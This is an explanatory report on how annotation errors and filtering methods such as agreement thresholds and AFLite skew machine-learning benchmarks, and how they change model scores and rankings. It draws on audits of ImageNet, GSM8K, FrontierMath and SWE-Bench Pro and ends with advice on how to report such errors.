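After filtering, the accurate answer is the more assertive one in 68% of the pairs, up from 50%. A model that always picked the more assertive answer would be right on half of the original pairs but would match the label on 75% of the pairs that remain. Raising the threshold to five of five would make the skew worse.

Filtering for agreement might also leave only easy pairs. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, checked this for a set of pairs that software created and filtered without crowdworkers. The pairs were conversations between a simulated customer and an AI agent that carries out tasks such as rebooking a flight. Chang and colleagues told the agent to perform badly, acceptably or well on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. The label for each pair came from these instructions, so the agent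 told to do better was the intended winner.

The instructions didn't always work, so two language models compared each pair without seeing the instructions, and a pair was removed if either model disagreed with its label. Of the first 1,125 pairs, 770 passed. Six people at the company where Chang and colleagues work then judged 150 unfiltered pairs, three people per pair, and rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). The label matched the majority's choice on 73% of all 150 pairs and on 85% of those that passed the filter. Average confidence was nearly the same, at 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after.

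Chang and colleagues conclude that filtering didn't make the task trivial. That seems right for difficulty as people felt it, although their test could only have detected a difference of about 0.2 between kept and rejected pairs. By criterion, however, survival was unequal:

| Criterion | Survivors of 50 pairs | Labels matching people, before | Labels matching people, after | Average accuracy of tested models |
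|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 42 | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Solving the problem | 36 | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Clarity | 26 | 62% | 81% | 62% |

The pairs that most often survived filtering were also the easiest for the 25 models later tested. The remaining errors were concentrated where the labels had been weakest, as in the sports and medicine example. About one label in 14 still conflicted with the human majority on friendliness, compared with about one in five on the other two criteria. The human judgments are themselves a shaky standard, since all three people agreed on only 51% of the pairs.

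Chang and colleagues partly fixed the imbalance by generating a new pair whenever the filter rejected one, up to two times. Friendliness made up 40% of the surviving pairs and clarity 25% in the sample of 150, compared with 36% and 32% in the final set of 1,000. Retries are cheap when software writes the items, and this whole set cost $23.63. Replacing rejected items written by crowdworkers means paying people to write and check new ones, mostly in the categories that are hardest to get right.

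### Filtering out items that a simple model can guess

The filters so far remove items that people or models get wrong or disagree about. Adversarial filtering removes items that a model gets right too easily. Its purpose is to get rid of annotation artifacts, such as the words "nobody" and "sleeping" that give away many contradictions in SNLI. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite for a benchmark of sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people or things a blank refers to. It works as follows:

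1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, which the builder then discards. For WinoGrande, this part had about 6,000 items.
2. Use that model to convert every other item into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train many simple classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random part of the data, and have each one predict the answers to the items it didn't see.
4. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were correct.
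5. Remove the highest-scoring items above a cutoff, and repeat steps 3 to 5 on the rest until few items qualify for removal.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applies AFLite to questions about the order of events, trained 20 classifiers and used a cutoff of 0.8. If 12 of the classifiers hadn't seen an item in training and 11 of them got it right, the item would score 0.92 and be removed. If only seven of the 12 got it right, it would score 0.58 and stay.

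The filtering method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) doesn't require a builder to know in advance which artifacts the data contain. The paper presents this as the main advantage over earlier methods, which targeted only known patterns. It also reports that filtering ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photos, lowered the strongest model's accuracy by nearly 21 percentage points. This drop shows that the test became harder but not why, since an item can be easy to predict because of an artifact or because it is a simple example of what the benchmark is meant to test.

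The method can also remove items by chance. On two-option questions, a classifier that has learned nothing useful still gets about half the answers right. If the classifiers are similar, they will tend to be right on the same items, and some items without any giveaway will score near 1.

Like the votes on stereotypes, AFLite can change the mix of items. Suppose SNLI's giveaway words make 60% of contradictions and 30% of neutral pairs predictable, and the filter removes all of these. If the dataset started with equal numbers of the two labels, it would end up with about 36 contradictions for every 64 neutral pairs. The builder can restore the balance by removing more neutral pairs, but the remaining contradictions would still be the unusual ones.

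The main objection is that the contents of a filtered test depend on which model was used to filter it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite to the validation sets of four benchmarks, using embeddings from models of different strengths. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the items. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two sets of commonsense questions, stronger models left fewer items. On SNLI and MNLI, there was no consistent trend, apart from the weakest model.

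Filtering out items that a model answers correctly can penalize that model and others like it. Suppose models X and Y each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and 100 of their 200 mistakes are on the same items. If a benchmark builder randomly removes three quarters of the items that X gets right, 400 items remain. X answers 200 of them correctly (50%) and Y answers about 275 (69%), a gap of 19 points between models that were equally accurate on the full set. If Y shared all of X's mistakes, it would also score 50%, so models that resemble X would look weaker than models that make different mistakes.

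PADMÉ's filter has the opposite risk, that it favors the models that did the filtering, because it keeps pairs on which they chose the intended answer. Those two models ranked seventh and twentieth of the 25 tested, so any advantage was too small to be obvious. Their task in the test was also different, because they scored one conversation at a time instead of comparing two.

AFLite can also raise the share of label errors. If an item has a wrong gold label, a classifier that predicts the true answer is counted as mistaken, so the item looks difficult. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and the filter removes 60% of the correctly labeled items but only 10% of the mislabeled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 11% of what remains. People checking labels by hand would therefore find more errors per hour if they checked after filtering, among the items that the classifiers consistently got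 wrong.

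## What label errors do to scores and rankings

How much label errors distort a benchmark's scores depends on how many labels are wrong and how often each model's answers match the wrong labels.

### Errors unrelated to the model's mistakes

Take a test with two possible answers in which a share e of the gold labels is wrong. If a model's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, a model with true accuracy a gets

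score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term counts the items on which the model and the label are both right. The second counts the items on which both are wrong, and so must agree, since there are only two possible answers.

If 8% of the labels are wrong, close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found among SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8%, and one with a true accuracy of 99% scores 91.2%. The better model makes 80% fewer mistakes, but judging by the scores it appears to make only 28% fewer.

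The formula can also be written as score = e + a(1 − 2e), so label errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − 2e. At an 8% error rate, this factor is 0.84, and a four-point gap becomes 3.4 points. At 25%, it would be 0.5. The better model still scores higher on average.

Label errors can, by chance, reverse the ranking of two models with close scores on a particular test. Suppose two models give different answers on 60 of 1,000 items, and the better one is right on 35 of them and the other on 25. Each wrong label among these 60 items moves a point from the model that was right to the one that was wrong. If 8% of labels are wrong, the weaker model finishes ahead about 1% of the time. If 30% are wrong, it finishes ahead about 24% of the time.

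When a question has more than two possible answers, a model that answers incorrectly rarely matches an incorrect label by chance. On tests with free numerical answers, the second term is close to zero, so the score is about a(1 − e).

A model that is always right scores 1 − e, or 92% in this example. Any model that scores much higher must be matching some of the wrong labels. A model can score 95% only if it matches at least three eighths of them.

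### Errors that the model repeats

When a model's mistakes do depend on the label errors, its score has two parts. If r is its accuracy on correctly labeled items and s is the share of wrong labels it matches, then

score = r(1 − e) + s × e

Here are three models on a two-answer test with 8% wrong labels:

| | Accuracy on correctly labeled items | Share of wrong labels matched | True accuracy | Score |
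|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 1% | 99% | 91.2% |
| Model B | 95% | 5% | 95% | 87.8% |
| Model C | 95% | 50% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Model C is the least accurate of the three but gets the highest score. It makes the same mistake as the crowd on half of the wrongly labeled items, so those wrong answers count as correct. Knowing the error rate doesn't fix this. Solving the first formula for a gives a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e), which recovers the true accuracy of models A and B exactly but wrongly gives 99.3% for model C.

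A model can learn a benchmark's errors by training on data from the same crowd, as with SQuAD 2.0's negated questions. It can also learn them from the source that misled the annotators, or from the benchmark's published answers if those are in its training data.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) measured how often models repeat errors from published sources. The researchers wrote 59 questions that a published official text and its later correction answer differently, and put them to five models without supplying the documents. Of the 295 answers, 57% matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. For example, all five models answered that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food is optional under an EU regulation, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

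With only 59 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. These errors also appeared in official publications, so the models' training data probably contained them more often than it would contain a crowdworker's mistake. Still, a model could plausibly repeat half of the wrong labels, as model C does, when the errors are public and the test forces a choice between two answers. On open questions the rate would be lower, since the five models gave the erroneous version in only 19% of all their answers.

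### An audit of ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first broad measurement of label errors in test data. It covered ten well-known test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. Confident learning flagged items that looked mislabeled, and five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The workers saw the published label and the label a classifier suggested instead, and said whether the item fit one, both or neither. A published label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers thought it fit.

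Workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, ranging from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for the audio set. The average error rate was at least 3.3%.

| Test set | Content | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos in 10 categories | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos in 256 categories | 1.54% |
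| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos in 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photos in 100 categories | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

None of the three text sets has crowd labels. The review labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, and the newsgroup labels come from where people posted the messages. The audit is therefore better evidence about test data in general than about crowdsourced language benchmarks.

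These rates are lower bounds because they count only errors among the items that the classifier flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged photo from nearly every category. The experts disputed the labels of 16% of the unflagged photos, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that ImageNet's true error rate is nearer 20% than 6%. That estimate uses a broad definition of error, since the published label and the alternative both fit most of the disputed unflagged photos, for example because the photo showed two objects. The experts found a single better label for only 3.2% of the unflagged photos and 17.7% of the flagged ones. About 11% of the photos had a flag, so around 5% of ImageNet has a plainly wrong label.

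Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models on ImageNet. Correcting or removing the wrong labels barely changed the overall ranking, but correcting them nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 photos for which workers had agreed on a better label. On these photos, NASNet, one of the largest models, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, one of the smallest, went from last to first.

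The larger models matched the wrong labels more often, much like model C. Northcutt and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The models may have learned the mistakes in ImageNet's training labels, which come from the same annotation process. Their designers may also have kept changes that raised scores on the flawed test.

The selection of photos may also explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 classifier flagged the suspicious photos and proposed the alternative labels, and a photo entered this subset only if workers accepted the proposed label. Models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second, and the smaller ResNet-18 came first.

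Northcutt and colleagues tested how many errors it would take to change the overall ranking by randomly removing correctly labeled photos, which raised the share of photos with corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%, which required removing roughly two thirds of the correctly labeled photos. The experiment assumes that a noisier dataset would contain more errors of the same kind, which may not be true if the extra errors were random slips.

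"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where a small model overtook a larger one once the share of corrected photos rose by five points. But only 18 photos had an agreed correction under the three-of-five rule. A model's accuracy on 18 photos has a standard error of up to 12 points, so this result deserves little weight.

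### Fifteen benchmarks cleaned by hand

Developers often stop using a benchmark when the best models reach 90% or 95%, because they assume the remaining mistakes are mostly label errors. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models, read every question that at least one model missed, and deleted or relabeled the faulty ones. They call the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

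The last column gives the share of the models' original mistakes that disappeared after the cleaning:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Deleted | Relabeled | Mistakes due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | Arithmetic | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
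| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU | High school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Logical deduction | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Object counting | Logic | 200 | 9 | 0 | 24% |
| Navigate | Logic | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TabFact | Claims about tables | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| HotpotQA | Reading | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP | Reading | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
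| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| VQA | Questions about photos | 600 | 352 | | |

VQA has no figures in the last two columns because Vendrow and colleagues had to rewrite all its answers in a new format.

Some of these counts give higher error rates than the paper's text does. Vendrow and colleagues write that 5% of GSM8K is faulty, but their count is 27 of 300 questions, or 9%. They also write that up to 30% of reading questions are faulty, which fits HotpotQA (29%) but not SQuAD 2.0, where 90 of 250 questions (36%) had problems.

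Crowdworkers wrote or labeled TabFact, the three reading benchmarks and VQA. Vendrow and colleagues deleted 37% of the questions they sampled from these five benchmarks and 4% of those from the other ten. This comparison exaggerates the difference between crowdworkers and other sources. Many of the deleted reading questions were open-ended, with too many acceptable answers to list. The other ten benchmarks include logic puzzles generated by a program, so their labels follow from a rule.

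Faulty questions lower model scores less than their number suggests. On GSM8K, the average model made 10.1 mistakes before cleaning and 5.2 after, so the 27 faulty questions accounted for about five mistakes. The model gave the published answer to the other 22 or so. On SVAMP and SQuAD 2.0, the average model gave the published answer to about half of the faulty questions. A model can often infer what a muddled question was meant to ask, and it may have seen the answer in training. Label errors and model answers are far from independent on these benchmarks, and the ceiling of 1 − e is a poor guide to the highest possible score.

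Cleaning raised average accuracy on GSM8K only from 96.6% to 98.1%, but it matters more for ranking strong models. Of the 24 models tested, 14 made one to five mistakes on the 274 cleaned questions, so their answers to the 27 faulty questions could easily decide their order. Even the cleaned version can't rank these 14 reliably, since a difference of two or three mistakes could be chance.

The cleaning also exposed real failures that a developer would have missed by attributing the last few percentage points of error to bad labels. The best model, OpenAI's o1, missed an average of 0.75% of the cleaned questions across five groups of tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Small, missed 11.09%. Most mistakes on the Winograd questions were the models' own. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which went badly because "it got full of ink," and most models took "it" to mean the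 pen rather than the coffee. Three models almost always named the first of two events when asked which happened second. The models tested were the leading ones of January 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, and Truong and colleagues later found more invalid questions in GSM8K and MMLU's high school mathematics. Truong's team used a statistic that measures whether the models that get a question right also do well on the rest of the test. They used it to select 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks for experts to review. In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 had serious flaws.

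Corrections can also be wrong. A hundred of the MMLU questions also appear in MMLU-Redux, the expert review that provided known errors for the later consensus audit. The two sets of corrections differ on one question, where the expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, according to Vendrow and colleagues.

### Two expert-level tests

Expert authors make errors as well. FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked, with funding from OpenAI. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, said it then knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a real rate of 10% to be cautious. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.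 A month later it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Each FrontierMath problem has an exact answer, often a large number, so a model can hardly ever match a wrong key by accident, and a high error rate limits the score it can reach. In the first version, the error rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3, the less difficult part, so the practical maximum there was about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest part, where the error rate was 40%. Dividing by the share of sound problems gives about 88% and 63%, whereas a reader of the original scores would have concluded that the model still couldn't solve half of the easier problems.

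When Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, it rescales scores on tests with a known error rate so that the highest possible score becomes one, according to its *Included benchmarks* page. This rescaling assumes that a model would solve the same share of the faulty problems, once corrected, as of the sound ones. Mistakes may be more common in harder problems, in which case the rescaled scores are too high.

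It also assumes that no model has learned the incorrect answer keys. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On Tier 4, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

After the correction, scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed similar. The formula predicts this when s is close to zero for every model, because each score is then the true accuracy times the same factor.

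Errors in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, both raise and lower scores. Each task requires a model to change a real software project, and the model passes if its code passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

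OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names in the original code.

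Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions lower scores by causing good solutions to fail, while tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

The best models went from passing 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, or 10.3% of all tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Weak tests can account for up to 9.4 of those 10.3 percentage points. For the rest, the model must have guessed what a vague task required or remembered the original code, which is public for many of these projects. Dividing 80.3% by the share of sound tasks, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath, would give an accuracy of 115%.

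### When the order changes

A Stanford (2025) article about the work of Truong and colleagues warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalize better ones. Apart from chance, this happens only if the weaker model matches more of the wrong labels than the stronger one. If a fraction e of the items are mislabeled and the stronger model leads by d points on the correctly labeled items, the weaker model overtakes it only if its rate of matching the wrong labels is more than d(1 − e)/e points higher.

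| Share of wrong labels | Extra share of wrong labels needed to overcome a one-point gap | Largest gap that label errors can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points | 1.0 point |
| 3.3% | 29 points | 3.4 points |
| 8% | 11.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 30% | 2.3 points | 43 points |

The ImageNet ranking barely moved because only 2.9% of the photos had an agreed correction. The errors therefore could not reverse a gap of more than about three points, and ResNet-18 trails NASNet by more than ten. The ranking also barely changed when *From Small to Large* removed 125 medical questions whose answer keys its model-based review had rejected. All twelve models gained two to three points, and the only change in order was between two tied DeepSeek models, which ended up 0.3 points apart.

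Correcting labels can change models' scores by very different amounts. When Nahum and colleagues corrected their labels, GPT-4 gained ten points and one small classifier lost three, though the audit favored GPT-4 because GPT-4 had helped choose which labels to check. With those changes, a classifier that started less than 13 points ahead of GPT-4 would fall behind it. Rankings are most likely to change when a benchmark compares different kinds of model, such as one trained on the benchmark's labels and one that has never seen them, because these models are the least likely to repeat the same errors.

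The leading models' scores usually differ by a point or two, so an error rate of 2% or 3% is enough to put their order in doubt. Removing the faulty items may reverse the ranking or leave too few items to tell the models apart.

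## How errors and filtering are reported

Papers that introduce datasets often leave out how many labels are wrong, what the filter removed, or both. Readers need the error count to judge whether label errors could have put two models in the wrong order, and they need to know what was removed to judge whether the filter skewed the benchmark.

### What dataset papers disclose

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They took the papers from Papers With Code, a website that lists datasets used in machine learning, and kept only those from leading venues in language research. In 298 of the papers, people had labeled the data or written the text. These are the shares of the 298 that mention each practice:

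| Practice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement | 156 | 52% |
| Having someone validate the annotations | 125 | 41% |
| Running a pilot study | 67 | 22% |
| Estimating an error rate | 54 | 18% |
| Training annotators | 55 | 18% |
| Filtering out data | 46 | 15% |
| Removing annotators | 39 | 13% |
| Using test questions | 28 | 9% |

Some researchers probably did more than they reported. But the sample leans toward recent, popular datasets from selective venues, so Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic. One author read all the papers and checked the annotations in several passes, so the survey has no inter-annotator agreement figure of its own.

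About 200 of the datasets had several labels per item to combine. For 46% of these datasets, the paper didn't clearly explain how the researchers combined the labels. Another 34% used majority voting, and only two papers used Dawid-Skene. A reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether a gold label needed three of five votes or all five.

Papers that reported annotator agreement often misused the measure. In 52% of cases, researchers gave the value with no interpretation. In 27%, they described it with words such as "high" or "fair," which often did not match the value. Some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Only 5% compared their value with one from an earlier study.

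Another 16% cited a published scale, such as the one from 1977 on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial." Klie and colleagues object that such cutoffs are arbitrary. Some researchers also applied the 1977 scale to tasks with more labels than it was meant for, and to Fleiss's kappa instead of Cohen's. Others reported Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, for data with more than two annotations per item.

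Many agreement figures are also imprecise. Of the 288 agreement values in the survey, 91 came from only a subset of the dataset, and half of those subsets had 200 items or fewer. None of the papers gave a confidence interval for agreement.

### What language model benchmarks disclose

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, mainly to study construct validity, which is how well a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way, so a reader who sees only the score could easily take a small lead too seriously.

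Benchmarks can also inherit errors from the data they reuse. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones. In their checklist, they advise researchers who do this to report the strengths and weaknesses of the older data, compare scores on the old and new versions, and verify the quality of all items.

The review can't show how many benchmark builders verified their items, because the reviewers' questionnaire had no question about this. Bean and colleagues illustrate their checklist with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They note that annotators tested it for reliability before release, and they call it generally valid. But Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions in a sample of 300, so a statement that someone checked the items can't replace an error rate.

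The review's own figures are approximate too. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the benchmarks, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time.

### A before-and-after comparison

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes its filtering in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether models assign responsibility and blame as people do. Some scenarios follow classic psychology studies, and others are rewritten Reddit posts about everyday conflicts. Each question asks how responsible or blameworthy one person in a scenario is, with the options high, medium, low and no.

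Two experts in social psychology, rather than crowdworkers, independently labeled 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues dropped the 1,161 questions on which the experts disagreed and kept the other 7,639. They report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.826, calculated before this filtering. The experts agree on every remaining question because of the filtering, so agreement measured afterward would not show how consistently they labeled.

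Yu and colleagues also published tables of the benchmark's composition before and after filtering. Its broad composition stayed nearly the same. The share of questions based on psychology studies rose from 60.7% to 62.5%, and the shares of three kinds of relationship between the people in those scenarios each changed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The labels changed more. These are the counts for the blame questions based on psychology studies, with the share of each label that survived:

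| Label | Before filtering | After filtering | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 (21.8%) | 556 (23.8%) | 95% |
| Medium | 733 (27.4%) | 550 (23.5%) | 75% |
| Low | 744 (27.8%) | 639 (27.3%) | 86% |
| No | 612 (22.9%) | 592 (25.3%) | 97% |
| All | 2,672 | 2,337 | 87% |

The filter removed a quarter of the questions labeled "medium" but only 3% of those labeled "no." Experts can easily differ by one step in either direction when someone deserves moderate blame, but they have little to disagree about when a person is plainly blameless.

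This shift alone would change scores only slightly. A model that is right on 70% of the questions labeled "high" or "no" and 40% of the others would score 53.4% on the original mix and 54.7% on the filtered one. The filter probably raises scores by more, because questions that divide experts are likely to be harder for models than others with the same label.

The last column is more informative than the changes in share. When a filter keeps 87% of the questions, even a large difference in survival rates changes the shares only slightly. For example, the filter removed 11% of the questions about people who had a duty to prevent the harm and 19% of the questions about people who had no such duty, but the first group's share rose only from 50.8% to 53.2%.

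Tables like these have several blind spots:

- **Whose label counts.** A disputed question has two labels, but the "before" column counts each question once. Yu and colleagues don't explain which expert's label they used. Using the other expert's would change that column and the survival rates.
- **Combinations of attributes.** Suppose a benchmark has 100 items for each combination of two languages and two tasks. A filter that removes half of the English responsibility items and half of the Chinese blame items leaves 150 items in each language and 150 for each task. Separate tables for language and task would show no skew at all.
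- **Unrecorded attributes.** The tables can cover only the properties that someone recorded for every item.
- **Reasons for disagreement.** The counts don't distinguish a question that allows two answers from one that an expert misread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the distributions doesn't recover the disagreements they excluded.

### The figures a reader needs

The table below lists the most useful things to report about errors and filtering.

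| Figure | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of labels per item | Judge how reliable a majority is, and find items that only one person labeled |
| Agreement before and after filtering | Separate the annotators' consistency from the effect of the filter |
| Rules and thresholds | Repeat the filter, or estimate how many careful workers it removed |
| Retention by attribute | See which kinds of item the filter removed most often |
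| Error rate from a random recheck, with an interval | Judge how large a gap between models has to be to mean something |
| Scores on the original and cleaned versions | See how much the results depend on the cleaning |

Klie and colleagues recommend reporting several of these, including the error rate and how researchers combined labels, along with the annotators' backgrounds. They also want conferences to add questions about annotation quality to their author checklists. Their reporting recommendations omit retention by attribute, which matters most for detecting the kind of skew in Yu and colleagues' tables.

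It is useful to publish thresholds even when they seem arbitrary. An IBM team that collected judgments of arguments published its cutoff for failed test questions, so readers can estimate how many careful workers the rule removed.

Every error count also needs a denominator. In the recent consensus audit of MMLU, 63 of the 69 disputed answer keys were wrong, which is 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of the 5,406 questions audited.

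### Calculating an interval for a recheck

Researchers estimate how many wrong labels remain in a finished benchmark by having careful people check a random sample of it. Among the papers in Klie and colleagues' survey, the median sample had 200 items and the median error rate was 6%, which would be 12 wrong labels in a sample of that size.

The true error rate could be higher or lower than 6%, because another random sample would contain a different number of errors. The exact binomial interval, which Klie and colleagues used, includes every error rate that fits the observed count reasonably well:

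1. Find the rate so low that a sample of 200 would contain 12 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. This is about 3.1%.
2. Find the rate so high that a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. This is about 10.2%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 3.1% to 10.2%. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, that would be anywhere from about 310 to 1,020 wrong labels. Larger samples narrow it:

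| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.1% to 10.2% |
| 500 | 30 | 4.1% to 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4.6% to 7.7% |

Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. None of the papers in their survey gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many chose a round number such as 100 or 200. Estimating a separate error rate for each attribute, such as topic, requires a large sample for each one. If a topic contributes only 50 items to the recheck and three are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that topic's error rate runs from about 1% to 17%.

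The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. TACRED is a dataset for identifying relations such as a person's employer. Its creators checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, or 20 errors, which gives an interval from 4.1% to 10.1%. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. At that rate, 300 random items would contain about 72 errors, so chance can't explain the gap. The first checkers may have missed errors or applied a looser standard.

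Checkers also need to work on a random sample. A third group estimated that about half of TACRED's labels were wrong, but its sample was smaller and unrepresentative. It also helps if checkers choose their own answer before seeing the gold label, as the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study did.

### Scores on both versions

Researchers who clean a benchmark can show the effect by testing the same models on both versions. Brunello and colleagues did this for the two logic datasets they corrected, and also gave scores for the items they judged unambiguous. These are the results, in percent, for the 100 entries from MALLS:

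| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas | Corrected, unambiguous entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 | 52.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

Gemma's lead over the next model is 14 points on the original data, 18 on the corrected data and 29 on the unambiguous entries. Reporting only one of these results would give readers a very different idea of the gap, depending on which was chosen. There are only 49 unambiguous entries, so the scores on them are the least precise.

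A before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret if the cleaning deletes some items and relabels others. For example, a model might match 850 of 1,000 gold labels before cleaning. Researchers then delete 100 flawed items, 40 of which the model had matched, and correct some of the remaining labels, which gives the model a net gain of 30 matches.

| Version | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% |
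| Flawed items deleted, old labels | 810 of 900 | 90.0% |
| Flawed items deleted, corrected labels | 840 of 900 | 93.3% |

The middle row shows that most of the gain comes from deleting items. Deletion can also remove questions that are sound but hard, so a row like this would be useful in any study that scores models on a cleaned subset. One such study is *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, in which Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers in three tests of social reasoning, then re-scored models on cleaned subsets.

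### Releasing individual labels and rejected data

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* distinguishes four levels of detail in what researchers publish about their annotations. Each makes more kinds of checking possible:

| What researchers publish | What others can check |
|---|---|
| One combined label per item | Whether the label seems right |
| The votes for each label | Which items divided the workers, and what a stricter cutoff would remove |
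| Each anonymous worker's labels | Whether Dawid-Skene or MACE would give different labels, and who may be a spammer |
| Each worker's labels and background | Whether groups of workers answer differently |

Klie and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels alongside the combined ones, so that others can reproduce the result and study the disagreement. The individual labels are enough to recalculate Fleiss's kappa, even without a record of who gave them. Estimating each worker's reliability also requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

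Rejected data are useful for testing the filter, but Fleisig and colleagues found that few datasets keep the answers of known spammers. Researchers can mark rejected items and workers with the reason for rejection instead of deleting them. SNLI similarly keeps pairs without a majority label in its published files.

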